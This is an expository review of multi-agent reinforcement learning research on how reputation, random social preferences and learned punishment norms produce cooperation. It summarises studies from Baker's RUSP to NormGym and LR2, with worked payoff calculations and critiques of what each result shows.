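Other models from 2026 use reputation to change how agents learn. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), an agent's reputation determines how much it explores.

In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a donation game with its four neighbours. A fixed formula raised an agent's reputation when it helped and lowered it when it refused. The average reputation of an agent's neighbours determined how much their payoffs counted in its own reward. An agent learned only from its own payoff if its neighbours had no reputation, and only from their average payoff if they all had the highest possible reputation.

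Helping costs the agent c per encounter and raises its neighbours' average payoff by b/4, since each neighbour also plays with three others. If r is the average reputation of the neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1, helping increases the agent's reward when

r > c / (c + b/4)

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.44. Reputations in the simulations started at random values averaging 0.5, which would have given many agents a reason to help from the beginning.

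In the simulations, all agents could learn to cooperate when b was at least about 3.4 times c. As the ratio fell below this, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At a ratio of about 3.1, some runs ended with about 80% of agents cooperating and others with none, depending on chance differences at the start. Cooperation survived if clusters of helpers grew large enough for the helpers to raise one another's reputations. These clusters then spread across the grid.

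In Zhao and colleagues' model, reputation changes the reward from which agents learn, by making them benefit from their neighbours' payoffs. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that it neither changes the payoffs of the game nor directly rewards cooperation. A good reputation makes its holder's neighbours give more weight to the payoffs of those around them. It doesn't earn the holder better treatment, as it would under indirect reciprocity, because agents deciding whether to help see only how many agents in their neighbourhood helped in the last round, not anyone's reputation.

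## Agents trained with random concern for one another

In Zhao and colleagues' model, a neighbourhood's reputation determined how much an agent benefited from its neighbours' payoffs. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, also gave agents a stake in one another's payoffs, but set its size at random, regardless of what the agents had done. The agents had no labels or assessment rule. They saw what others did and had to learn whether it mattered. When tested with only their own payoffs counting, the trained agents still cooperated, and in some runs they treated a partner according to how it had treated others.

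### Mixing the rewards

Baker calls the method "randomized uncertain social preferences", or RUSP. At the start of each training episode, the program takes three steps:

1. It divides the agents into groups at random, with every possible combination of group sizes equally likely. Some agents may be on their own.
2. For each agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every member of the group, including the agent itself. It then scales these numbers so that they add up to 1. Agents outside the group get a weight of 0.
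3. It shows each agent a noisy copy of everyone's weights.

If agent j earns rⱼ in the game, agent i learns from the mixed reward

rᵢ′ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight of j's payoff in i's reward. Another agent k sees this weight as a random number drawn from a normal distribution centred on Tᵢⱼ. The program chooses the amount of noise separately for each agent and each weight, up to a maximum σ_max. One agent may therefore know a relationship almost exactly while another can hardly make it out. Agents know how noisy their own readings are, but not how noisy the others' are.

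Suppose that A and B share a group and C is alone. A draws 0.9 for itself and 0.6 for B, which scale to 0.6 and 0.4. B draws 0.1 for A and 0.4 for itself, which scale to 0.2 and 0.8. The matrix is then:

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's reward** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **B's reward** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **C's reward** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Baker used a two-sided donation game in which helping takes c = 2 from the helper and gives b = 4 to the partner. If A puts a weight of 0.4 on B's payoff and 0.6 on its own, helping B immediately raises A's reward by 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4. If B puts a weight of only 0.2 on A's payoff, helping A changes B's reward by 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8. In a group of two, helping immediately raises the helper's reward when the weight on the partner's payoff exceeds one third.

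### Why conduct becomes worth reading

An agent that knew all the weights could decide whom to help without watching anyone, but one that doesn't can learn something by watching a partner that does. Baker compares this to a team in which only one member knows the task, so the others have to follow that member's lead.

The size of this effect can be calculated for two agents, although the calculation is not in Baker's paper. The agents share a group in half of all episodes. Within a group, the partner's weight exceeds one third 75% of the time. Suppose one agent knows the weights and helps only when helping benefits it immediately, while the other knows nothing. The informed agent's help then means that the two share a group, while its refusal lowers the chance that they do from 50% to 20%.

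For the uninformed agent, helping is worth 1 on average if the two agents share a group and −2 if they don't. If p is the probability that they share a group, the expected value of helping is 3p − 2. This is −0.5 before the agent has observed its partner, 1 after the partner helps and −1.4 after the partner refuses. The agent therefore does best to copy its partner, which is direct reciprocity, even though both agents consider only the next act.

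With three agents, A can also learn about B from how B treats C. Before A sees anything, the chance that it shares a group with B is 44%. If A sees an informed B help C, the chance rises to 75%, because B and C must share a group and A often belongs to it as well. If B refuses to help C, the chance falls to 29%. This evidence is weaker than in the two-agent case. After seeing B help C, A only breaks even by helping B, so it needs another reason to help.

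The inference changes if A already knows that C is not in its group. B's help for C then proves that B isn't in A's group either, while a refusal makes it slightly more likely that B is. This matches Stern Judging, a norm under which helping a bad agent counts as bad. Dividing agents into separate groups rewards something like this rule during training, even though no one programmed it.

### Two agents

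Each agent used a neural network that had a memory of the episode so far and was trained by a standard policy-gradient method. After each round, the episode ended with probability 0.1, so episodes lasted ten rounds on average. For testing, Baker set every agent's weight on its own payoff to 1, removed the noise and let the agents play exactly ten rounds.

Over ten training runs, agents that had trained with selfish rewards throughout ended up always refusing. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. They were not simply generous, because they refused a fixed partner that never helped more often than one that always helped. Variations in the training show which ingredients mattered:

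| Training | Result in the selfish test |
|---|---|
| Random weights, independent noise | cooperation and reciprocity |
| Random weights, both agents equally uncertain but with different readings | cooperation, but weaker reciprocity |
| Random weights, both agents with identical noisy readings | refusal |
| Nearly equal sharing within groups, no noise | no reciprocity |

When agents have identical readings, an agent can't learn anything from its partner's behavior, so the calculation above would predict the third result. In the second row, agents often kept helping a partner that always refused to help in return. Random weights without noise could also produce reciprocity between two agents, but it was less stable.

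The other important part of the method was training with old versions of the network. In self-play, all agents tend to settle on the same behaviour, and if an agent's partners all refuse to help, it never learns how to respond to one that does. Baker therefore gave each agent a 10% chance of being replaced by a version drawn at random from all of training so far. Developers of game-playing systems commonly do this to keep opponents varied, and here it made reciprocity much more stable.

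### Watching others play

To look for indirect reciprocity, Baker trained agents in groups of three. In each round two randomly chosen agents played while the third watched, and episodes lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent carried a string of 16 random numbers that let the others recognise it. The program drew new strings for every episode, so an agent's record lasted only as long as the episode.

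In the first test, called Hold Out, a program that always helped or always refused replaced one of the three agents. It played against the second agent while the third watched, then played against the third in the final round. In that round, RUSP agents usually treated the program as it had treated the second agent. Agents trained with selfish rewards never learned to do this, and neither did RUSP agents trained without noise. Noise therefore mattered more here than in the two-agent game.

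The second test, Prior Rapport, was harder. Agent A first played a few rounds with B, another trained agent. B then played a program that always refused, and finally A played both of them. Ideally, A would have helped B and refused the program. A did favour B, by up to 60%, but that was the best result among runs that varied a good deal, so it is a poor guide to a typical run. Baker describes the behaviour as far from perfect. The effect appeared only in agents trained with noise and with a high share of past versions, well above the usual 10%.

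A referee in the paper's NeurIPS reviews (2020) asked whether Prior Rapport partly measures direct reciprocity. The referee seems to have misread the share of past versions, which applies only to training, but the concern is justified because A had already played with B and may have remembered how B treated it. Only A's treatment of the refuser must depend on what A saw happen to someone else. Hold Out avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence for indirect reciprocity.

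Neither test shows which standard the agents used to judge others. In Hold Out, the fixed program either always helped or always refused, and both Image Scoring and Stern Judging would generally favour the helper. Prior Rapport comes closer to separating them. If B refused the refuser, that would count against B under Image Scoring but in B's favour under Stern Judging. But A's own experience with B could also lead A to favour B. A cleaner test would let A watch two strangers, one refusing a known refuser and the other refusing a known helper.

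Baker also studied how agents form teams, and one experiment shows why unequal treatment is not enough to establish that agents respond to reputation. In a simulated world with food for only two of three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had evidently teamed up against it, but nothing indicates that they excluded it because it had behaved badly.

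### Selfish rewards at the end

Agents kept helping once they had no stake in one another's payoffs, partly because helping a reciprocating partner is in a selfish agent's interest. Two agents that always help each earn 2 per round, or about 20 over an average episode, whereas an agent that refuses a partner who then never helps again earns 4 once. Universal refusal is also stable, and random concern helped the agents avoid it by making some of them help before anyone reciprocated.

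Habit may explain the rest of the cooperation. In training, an agent whose own reward was purely selfish could still meet a partner that thought they shared a group, and it could not see the partner's uncertainty. Baker also reports, without figures, that agents generally did better in the selfish test if they were told that their readings were very uncertain, even though the readings were exact. This suggests some of the cooperation depends on agents still suspecting that they might share a group.

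Baker tested the agents with selfish rewards but had trained them partly with rewards that included concern for one another. Baker did not report what happens if training continues with that concern permanently removed, or whether a new learner could find a way to exploit the trained agents. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocity can carry over to selfish play, but not whether it would last if the agents kept learning from selfish rewards. It is still a stricter test than that of Anastassacos and colleagues, who measured cooperation while their agents were receiving the introspective bonus.

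### Was it the first?

Baker wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first evidence of an emergent reputation system and indirect reciprocity among learning agents in social dilemmas. The claim is plausible if learning and reputation systems are defined narrowly. Yamamoto and colleagues evolved assessment rules in 2017, but through imitation rather than learning from each agent's own rewards. Baker's agents had no built-in place to store a reputation, only a general-purpose memory. One referee agreed that researchers had long thought such reciprocity possible but had not shown it convincingly.

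However, the result is a reputation system only in a loose sense. All the current agents were copies of one network, so they shared a way of judging from the start, whereas separate learners, like those of Anastassacos and colleagues, have to reach that agreement. The agents also saw every act without error, so they didn't have to give labels a meaning, and no mirror convention could arise. In terms of the simple model, only D, the response to conduct, had to emerge. Finally, each agent judged only for itself. Its opinions guided its own acts, so an inaccurate opinion could directly reduce its reward, whereas a judge who assigns public labels gains almost nothing from being accurate.

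Two referees thought the paper ground-breaking and two thought it unready, according to NeurIPS's meta-review (2020). The meta-reviewer found the results compelling but doubted the method's robustness and asked for a theoretical basis. Other reviewers complained that Baker had compared RUSP only with selfish training, and had used only one set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Baker does cite some theory. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and others showed that rational players will often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of known length if they are unsure whether the other player prefers to cooperate. But that result applies to players who already reason correctly, not to networks that start at random.

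### Replications and successors

No independent replication of the three-agent tests seems to have appeared by late 2026. Baker later reported that allowing negative weights, so that some agents gain from others' losses, made reputation emerge much more stably, but gave no figures. The method may not transfer easily to larger games. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) describes an attempt to train one network on randomly changing reward weights in Agar.io, a game in which players grow by absorbing one another. Training was very unstable, and the network behaved almost the same whatever the weights.

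Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) later replaced random groups with permanent ones in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*. They divided 30 learners into teams whose members shared rewards equally, and told each learner only which team its partner belonged to. With five teams of six and c = 1, the learners helped teammates but refused outsiders when b was 2. When b was 5, they helped outsiders too, although they still had an incentive to refuse in any single meeting. The learners couldn't recognise individuals, so any reputation must have belonged to the team. Because teammates shared rewards throughout, this is weaker evidence than Baker's selfish test.

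Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, made concern depend on conduct. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" values another agent's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is a reciprocator too:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ Bᵢⱼ

Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to j being of its own type. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each act it sees, taking into account what the other agent believed at the time. Refusing to help a selfish agent therefore does little damage to an agent's reputation, but helping a known selfish agent marks the helper as an unconditional altruist rather than a reciprocator.

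In simulated evolution with ten agents, reciprocators became the most common type even when no pair met twice, as long as others saw enough of their actions. Selfish agents took over once observers misread about 7.5% of what they saw. The model shows how well agents can do by inferring others' concern from their behavior, but not how they might learn to do so, because the designers supplied both the conditional concern and the method of inference.

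*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* raises the question of whether cooperation requires such concern. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained purely selfish agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same benefit-to-cost ratio as Baker's. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced and had to work it out from how the partner played over 100 rounds. They learned to cooperate with one another, but learned to defect when the researchers told them who the partner was or removed the fixed strategies.

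Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to a sequence of steps, which they reproduced one at a time. An agent trained with varied partners learns to adapt within an episode. This leaves it open to extortion, because a partner can make helping the agent's best response while giving less in return. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards helping. With one of the two learning algorithms, however, some pairs of extortionists later went back to refusing to help.

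Both studies found that agents reciprocated reliably only when they were uncertain about their partners and had partners who behaved in different ways. Baker created this variety mainly by giving agents random concern for one another, and Weis and colleagues by using fixed strategies, so concern for others is probably one of several ways to produce it. But Weis and colleagues studied only pairs, where an agent has no third party to watch. Their study therefore did not test whether varied partners alone would lead selfish agents to judge strangers by how they treat others.

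Other researchers have gone back to specifying the standard themselves. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) combines uncertainty about the game with a fixed social norm and "steering agents" whose behaviour never changes. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents use fixed assessment rules to form private opinions, then share those opinions with their neighbours. Each agent's reputation is included in its reward.

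## Agents that learn what their group punishes

A reputation label affects an agent only if others later act on it. Punishment lowers an agent's reward directly, so researchers have also studied agents that can punish one another. In this work, a norm is a shared pattern of what agents punish. Offenders get a clearer signal than in reputation games, but the group still has to agree on what to punish, and its members need a reason to punish. The main experiments differ in how much of this agreement and motivation the agents have to develop themselves.

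### A taboo on poisonous berries

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-dimensional world in which agents collect berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of each further berry it eats drops to 1 point. By then it may have eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one caused the drop.

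Agents can also fire a punishing beam. The user loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, a mark that only the other agents can see. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with an additional taboo on a harmless berry. They call the extra taboo a "silly rule".

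Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them played in each episode. Unlike groups without a taboo, groups with the useful taboo learned to avoid the poison and eventually earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

Adding the silly taboo to the useful one helped for a while. The researchers trained 15 populations with each set of taboos and divided training into ten periods. Groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also spent less time poisoned.

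### Enforcement before compliance

Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, since both sides lose points when this happens. They then hit marked agents increasingly often. They began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishment became rarer because there were fewer offenders.

The payoffs explain this order. If an agent believes that its target is marked with probability p, hitting it changes the agent's payoff by

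15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

so punishing pays only if p exceeds about 0.57. An agent must therefore learn to recognise marked agents before it can profit from punishing them. For a potential offender, what matters is how much eating a taboo berry raises its risk of punishment. The berry is worth 4 points and a hit costs 35, so avoiding it pays in the short run once eating it raises the risk by more than about 11 percentage points. If agents hit others indiscriminately, or rarely hit anyone, there is no such difference to learn from.

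Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of the silly rule to extra practice at punishing. With two taboo colours, agents initially break taboos more often, so others get more chances to learn to punish. This practice helps enforce both taboos, because chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. To comply, agents have to learn to recognise each forbidden colour separately, but they learn this faster when punishment is reliable.

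Because the researchers changed only the number of taboos, the experiment is good evidence that the extra taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that practice explains the improvement is weaker. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more often early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.39). The researchers also put individual agents in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent, and timed how quickly they approached the berry or attacked the marked agent. Agents trained with the extra taboo were quicker to punish and more inclined to avoid the poison. This test measured what each agent had learned without interference from the others, but the correlations followed a similar pattern.

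The silly rule's benefit also depends on the setting. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently, and it helped most with eight players, the default number. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, but none that also had the silly rule did.

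The environment marked every offender without error and rewarded agents for punishing them, so no agent had to work out what deserves punishment. In the simple model of reputation, the designers fixed J, the dependence of labels on conduct, at its maximum, and rewarded agents for raising D, the dependence of conduct on labels. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the classification and a "hefty reward" for acting on it. Their experiment shows how agents learn to enforce and obey a norm that is given to them.

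### Letting the group decide what to punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the norm open. In their "classifier norm model", published in a journal in 2023, no berry or action is taboo at the start. Agents can zap one another with a beam, and each agent tries to learn what the others zap:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. All agents receive the records of all such encounters.
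2. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that takes in an image of a situation and estimates whether the group would punish the agent in it.
3. An agent that zaps another earns a small internal reward if its own classifier predicts punishment, and pays a penalty if the classifier predicts approval. In most of the experiments, the penalty was twice the reward. Holding fire brings neither.
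4. Each agent also learns from the ordinary rewards of the game, including the losses it suffers when others zap it.

The internal reward gives agents an incentive to judge as the group does, which is missing from reputation games where judging brings no reward. Because this reward depends only on agreement with the group, it can support any norm the classifier can recognise.

### How a weak pattern becomes a norm

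Vinitsky and colleagues describe a "bandwagon effect", in which the model magnifies weak patterns in the agents' early, mostly random punishment. The training procedure in their appendix may explain why the effect is strong. Zaps are rarer than decisions not to zap, but the procedure gives both kinds of example equal total weight. A well-trained classifier therefore predicts punishment for anything the group punishes more often than average, even if the group rarely punishes it.

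Suppose half of all potential targets are grey and half are red. Agents zap grey ones in 3% of encounters and red ones in 1%, for an average of 2%. If zapped and unzapped encounters get equal total weight in training, the classifier outputs 0.60 for grey agents and 0.33 for red ones. Since the cutoff is 0.5, agents are now rewarded for zapping grey agents and penalized for zapping red ones. This turns a difference of two percentage points into a rule, and as agents follow it, the difference grows and becomes clearer in the next round of records.

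This resembles the driving game, where agents that copy the majority turn a small lead into a convention. Here the convention is about what to punish, so it can also remove the advantage of selfish behaviour. For example, if the group learns to punish grey agents, and those are the agents that do no work, it has begun to punish free-riding.

### One colour of berry

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games where agents had to share out work and agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in a different colour. Berries grow faster the more common their colour is. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Each agent would rather eat than plant, and each half would rather its own colour be the most common.

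According to the growth rule, a field of a single colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. If agents eat whatever grows, the possible norms compare as follows, before the costs of planting and punishment:

| Field | Berries grown | Average points per berry | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

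A blue norm is therefore a poor choice, but still much better than no norm.

Agents take on the colour they last planted and usually turn grey when they eat, so others can see what they have been doing. In the other game, a variant of Clean Up, apples grow only if agents remove mostly one of two kinds of pollution. Agents take on the colour of the pollution they last cleaned, and turn grey if they eat more than 20 apples in a row without cleaning.

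The baseline was the same learning algorithm without the classifier and its internal reward. Over 20 training runs of Allelopathic Harvest and ten of Clean Up, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in total than the baseline agents. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour made up more than half of the field on average, but its share varied widely between runs. If half of a field is one colour and the rest is evenly divided, berries grow only an eighth faster than in an even mix, so much of the gain probably came from runs in which one colour filled well over half of the field.

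The groups zapped about as often as the baseline in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so they didn't earn more simply by punishing less. Instead, they punished different behaviour. Compared with the baseline, agents in Allelopathic Harvest were more likely to be zapped if they planted nothing or planted the second most common colour than if they planted the dominant one. This is evidence of a norm in the sense used here, because agents that departed from the common pattern were punished more.

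Groups sometimes settled on a bad norm. If agents planted blue early by chance and zapped those that didn't work, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group could stay with a colour that nobody preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues note that such outcomes were common, but don't report how many of the 20 runs ended with each colour. The results show that the model helps groups agree, but not that it reliably leads them to better norms.

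### A standard that stops changing

To get these results, the researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, after 100 million steps in Allelopathic Harvest (about a fifth of the run) and 50 million in Clean Up. When the classifiers kept learning in Clean Up, total rewards rose sharply, then quickly fell.

They suggest two possible reasons why the group did not maintain its standard on its own. Once agents have stopped free-riding, the records contain few examples of it, so the classifiers may forget that the group punishes it. Alternatively, agents may still zap some cooperators by mistake, and the classifiers may learn from these mistakes to recommend punishing cooperation.

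Freezing fixes whatever standard the agents have developed. They can still change how they act, but their internal rewards favour the same pattern of punishment for the rest of training. The designers are therefore partly responsible for the norms' long-run stability. The stage before freezing is better evidence of emergence, because the agents had to find a common pattern while both their judgements and their behaviour were changing.

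The public record also mattered, though less. When each agent could learn only from sanctions it saw itself, groups in Clean Up earned less than groups with a public record, but still more than the baseline. Setting the internal reward and penalty to the same size, slightly below the value of an apple, reduced earnings only a little.

Apart from the public record, the designers gave the agents a motivation to conform and common knowledge of which acts count as punishment. They also made past conduct visible through colour, which narrowed the range of possible norms. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents in a field of one colour had little left to replant, so they turned grey when they ate and looked like free-riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid this. The designers then changed the rule so that agents keep their colour more often as the field becomes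 more uniform. So although the designers left the norm open, the outcome still depended on how they displayed conduct.

### Assuming that shared rules exist

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave agents a stronger assumption, that everyone else already follows a common set of rules. Each agent tries to work out these rules from what others do. It starts by assigning a probability of 5% to each of 68 candidate rules, such as "don't take apples from another agent's land" or "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it".

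The agents use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. Suppose an agent walks around an apple on someone else's land. An agent interested only in apples would probably have taken it, so the observation makes a rule against taking it more likely. In this study, an agent treated a rule as established once its probability reached 95%. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% requires evidence 361 times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. If each observation is twice as likely under the rule, nine observations are enough.

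This makes learning very fast. A newcomer that joined three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learners can need millions. But the newcomer also accepted many rules that no one followed. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, which is roughly four real rules and nine false ones. For example, newcomers inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody had done so only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

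In another experiment, three agents started with no rules in common. Each regularly picked a few candidate rules at random, in proportion to their probability, and obeyed them for 15 steps. At the initial probability of 5%, each agent picked three or four rules at a time. The others took this behaviour as evidence that the rules existed, which made them more likely to try the same rules. Over 300 steps, this bandwagon effect led the agents to agree on some of the rules without any punishment.

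Many of the rules that emerged were useless. Two of the three most common prohibited moving when the river was very dirty, which is when it most needs cleaning. The third required "egalitarians", one of three roles in the game, to clean the river. Each of the three appeared in about 61% of the 13 runs. (The paper's table prints 0.61%, evidently a fraction labelled as a percentage.) A rule against moving while facing east appeared in 46%. Useless rules can survive because an agent that breaks a prohibition it has accepted receives an internal penalty of 1, equal in size to the reward for an apple. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better rules to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they obey.

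Whether a rule lasted as newcomers replaced agents that died depended on how easy it was to observe. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but all of the obligations died out, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied only to agents in a particular role, so newcomers saw few examples of it. Agents that weren't yet certain of an obligation also often stopped halfway through fulfilling it, which made the examples harder to interpret.

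Like Vinitsky and colleagues, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a motive to conform into their agents. They also gave the agents the list of possible rules. The agents assume that a shared standard exists, rather than learning from rewards whether one is worth having, and they can create one by acting on that assumption.

### Newcomers in an established group

Language models could in principle infer a norm without a list of candidates. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether they can do so from social interaction. A model controls a newcomer in a small simulated community, such as a café or a post office, with five to nine other agents. The community has one hidden norm, chosen from 50 arbitrary ones, such as a ban on using a certain door or a requirement to queue in a zigzag. Agents can physically break the norm, but a red X that everyone can see then appears on the offender.

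The newcomer has 200 steps to act, watch others and write down what it believes the norm to be. It then has to reach two goals in a series of new episodes without further learning. The main measure is how often it reaches both goals without breaking the norm once:

| Newcomer | Share of goals reached | Both goals reached, no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
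| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 100% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. The human figure is a less useful comparison because it uses only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Reinforcement learners trained from scratch on each norm for a million steps succeeded in at most 12.7% of episodes. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of episodes when the community moved to a different layout, so it had learned more than a route through one room.

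The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their stated beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It held this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without being sanctioned, and gave it up only after it was sanctioned itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents had nearly the opposite fault and mistook harmless regularities in others' behaviour for rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make that error in any of the eight cases where the researchers gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit.

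NormGym tests only half of the problem that agents face in self-play, because the newcomer doesn't have to help create the norm or decide whom to punish. The other agents follow scripts, the norm never changes, and the program identifies every violation correctly and immediately. But a group still forming a norm would give its members less consistent evidence, so the ability to learn from others' conduct would matter even more.

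Li and colleagues also tried to train this ability in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. This raised the success rate from zero to 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes, while training on either task alone produced at most one success. Even after training, the model almost never revised its beliefs in response to other agents' actions.

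## Agents whose reputation changes their reward

Designers can build reputation into the reward, so that a bad reputation lowers an agent's reward as immediately as punishment would. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). The agents learned to rate one another and cooperated almost all the time in a game where agents without reputations never did. But the reward formula made a high rating valuable from the start, so the agents developed only part of the norm themselves.

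### Two networks and a multiplier

LR2 places 400 agents on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent plays with its four neighbours and must either help all four or refuse all four. Two agents that help each other earn 1 each, and two that refuse earn 0. If only one helps, the refuser earns T and the helper earns S. With T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, this is the two-sided donation game with b = 1.3 and c = 0.3.

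Each agent has two neural networks. The decision network takes in the reputations of the agent and its neighbours, and outputs a probability of helping. The rating network takes in the neighbours' latest actions and the ratings the agent has received, and gives each neighbour a rating between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings from its neighbours.

The decision network doesn't learn from the game payoff r directly. It learns from

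r × [β + (1 − β)P]

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, reputation has no effect on the reward. If β is 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its whole payoff, while an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half.

LR2 trains the rating network with its own signal, which compares what an agent earns from each neighbour with the agent's average over all four. Suppose an agent helps, three of its neighbours help and the fourth refuses. The agent earns 1 from each helper and −0.3 from the refuser, for an average of 0.675. Each helper is 0.325 above the average, and the refuser is 0.975 below it.

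The training then accounts for how ratings affect what neighbours learn. Agents play, rate one another and update their decision networks. They then play again, and the program estimates how each agent's ratings contributed to its neighbours' new behaviour. It adjusts each agent's rating network to favour ratings that lead neighbours to behave in ways that benefit that agent. This gives agents a reason to judge well, which was missing when Anastassacos and colleagues let Q-learners assign labels. Each agent also has more influence as a judge here, since it supplies a quarter of each neighbour's ratings.

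The published formula adds up the four differences from the average, which always gives zero. So the program presumably applies the differences to each neighbour separately, as the paper's description implies.

Finally, the program penalises the rating network for disagreement. For each neighbour, it sums the squared differences between the agent's rating of that neighbour and the ratings given by the neighbour's other neighbours, then multiplies the sum by a weight μ. This penalty doesn't affect the reward for helping or refusing.

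### What the multiplier adds

Ren and colleagues trained the agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds and repeated each experiment five times. They compared LR2 with two simpler versions. In one, agents still rated one another and saw the ratings, but β was 1, so reputation didn't change their rewards. In the other, agents saw only what their neighbours had done in the past. The cooperation rates in two prisoner's dilemmas were:

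| Agents | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation observed only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2, reputation also changes the reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the milder game, where b is 11 times c, agents cooperated even though a high rating had no built-in value. This is the better evidence for an emergent norm, because the agents had to make the ratings matter through their own behaviour. But every agent kept the same four neighbours, so direct reciprocity could explain at least some of the cooperation. In the harder game, where b is about 4.3 times c, seeing reputations made no difference, and agents cooperated only when the multiplier was applied.

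The multiplier was also unnecessary in the chicken and stag hunt games tested. Agents with reputations cooperated at least 98% of the time in these games, whether or not reputation changed their rewards. Without reputations, agents cooperated about half the time in chicken and at most 28% of the time in stag hunts.

### Why cooperators survive in clusters

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how the multiplier changes the harder game. Suppose β is 0.5 and the ratings are already accurate, so that an agent that always helps has a reputation of 1 and one that always refuses has a reputation of 0. Their rewards per round are:

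| Neighbours that help | Reward for helping | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Helping brings a higher reward once at least two neighbours help, so LR2 gives the prisoner's dilemma the reward structure of a stag hunt. A lone helper can't sustain itself, but a square of four helpers can, because each has two helping neighbours.

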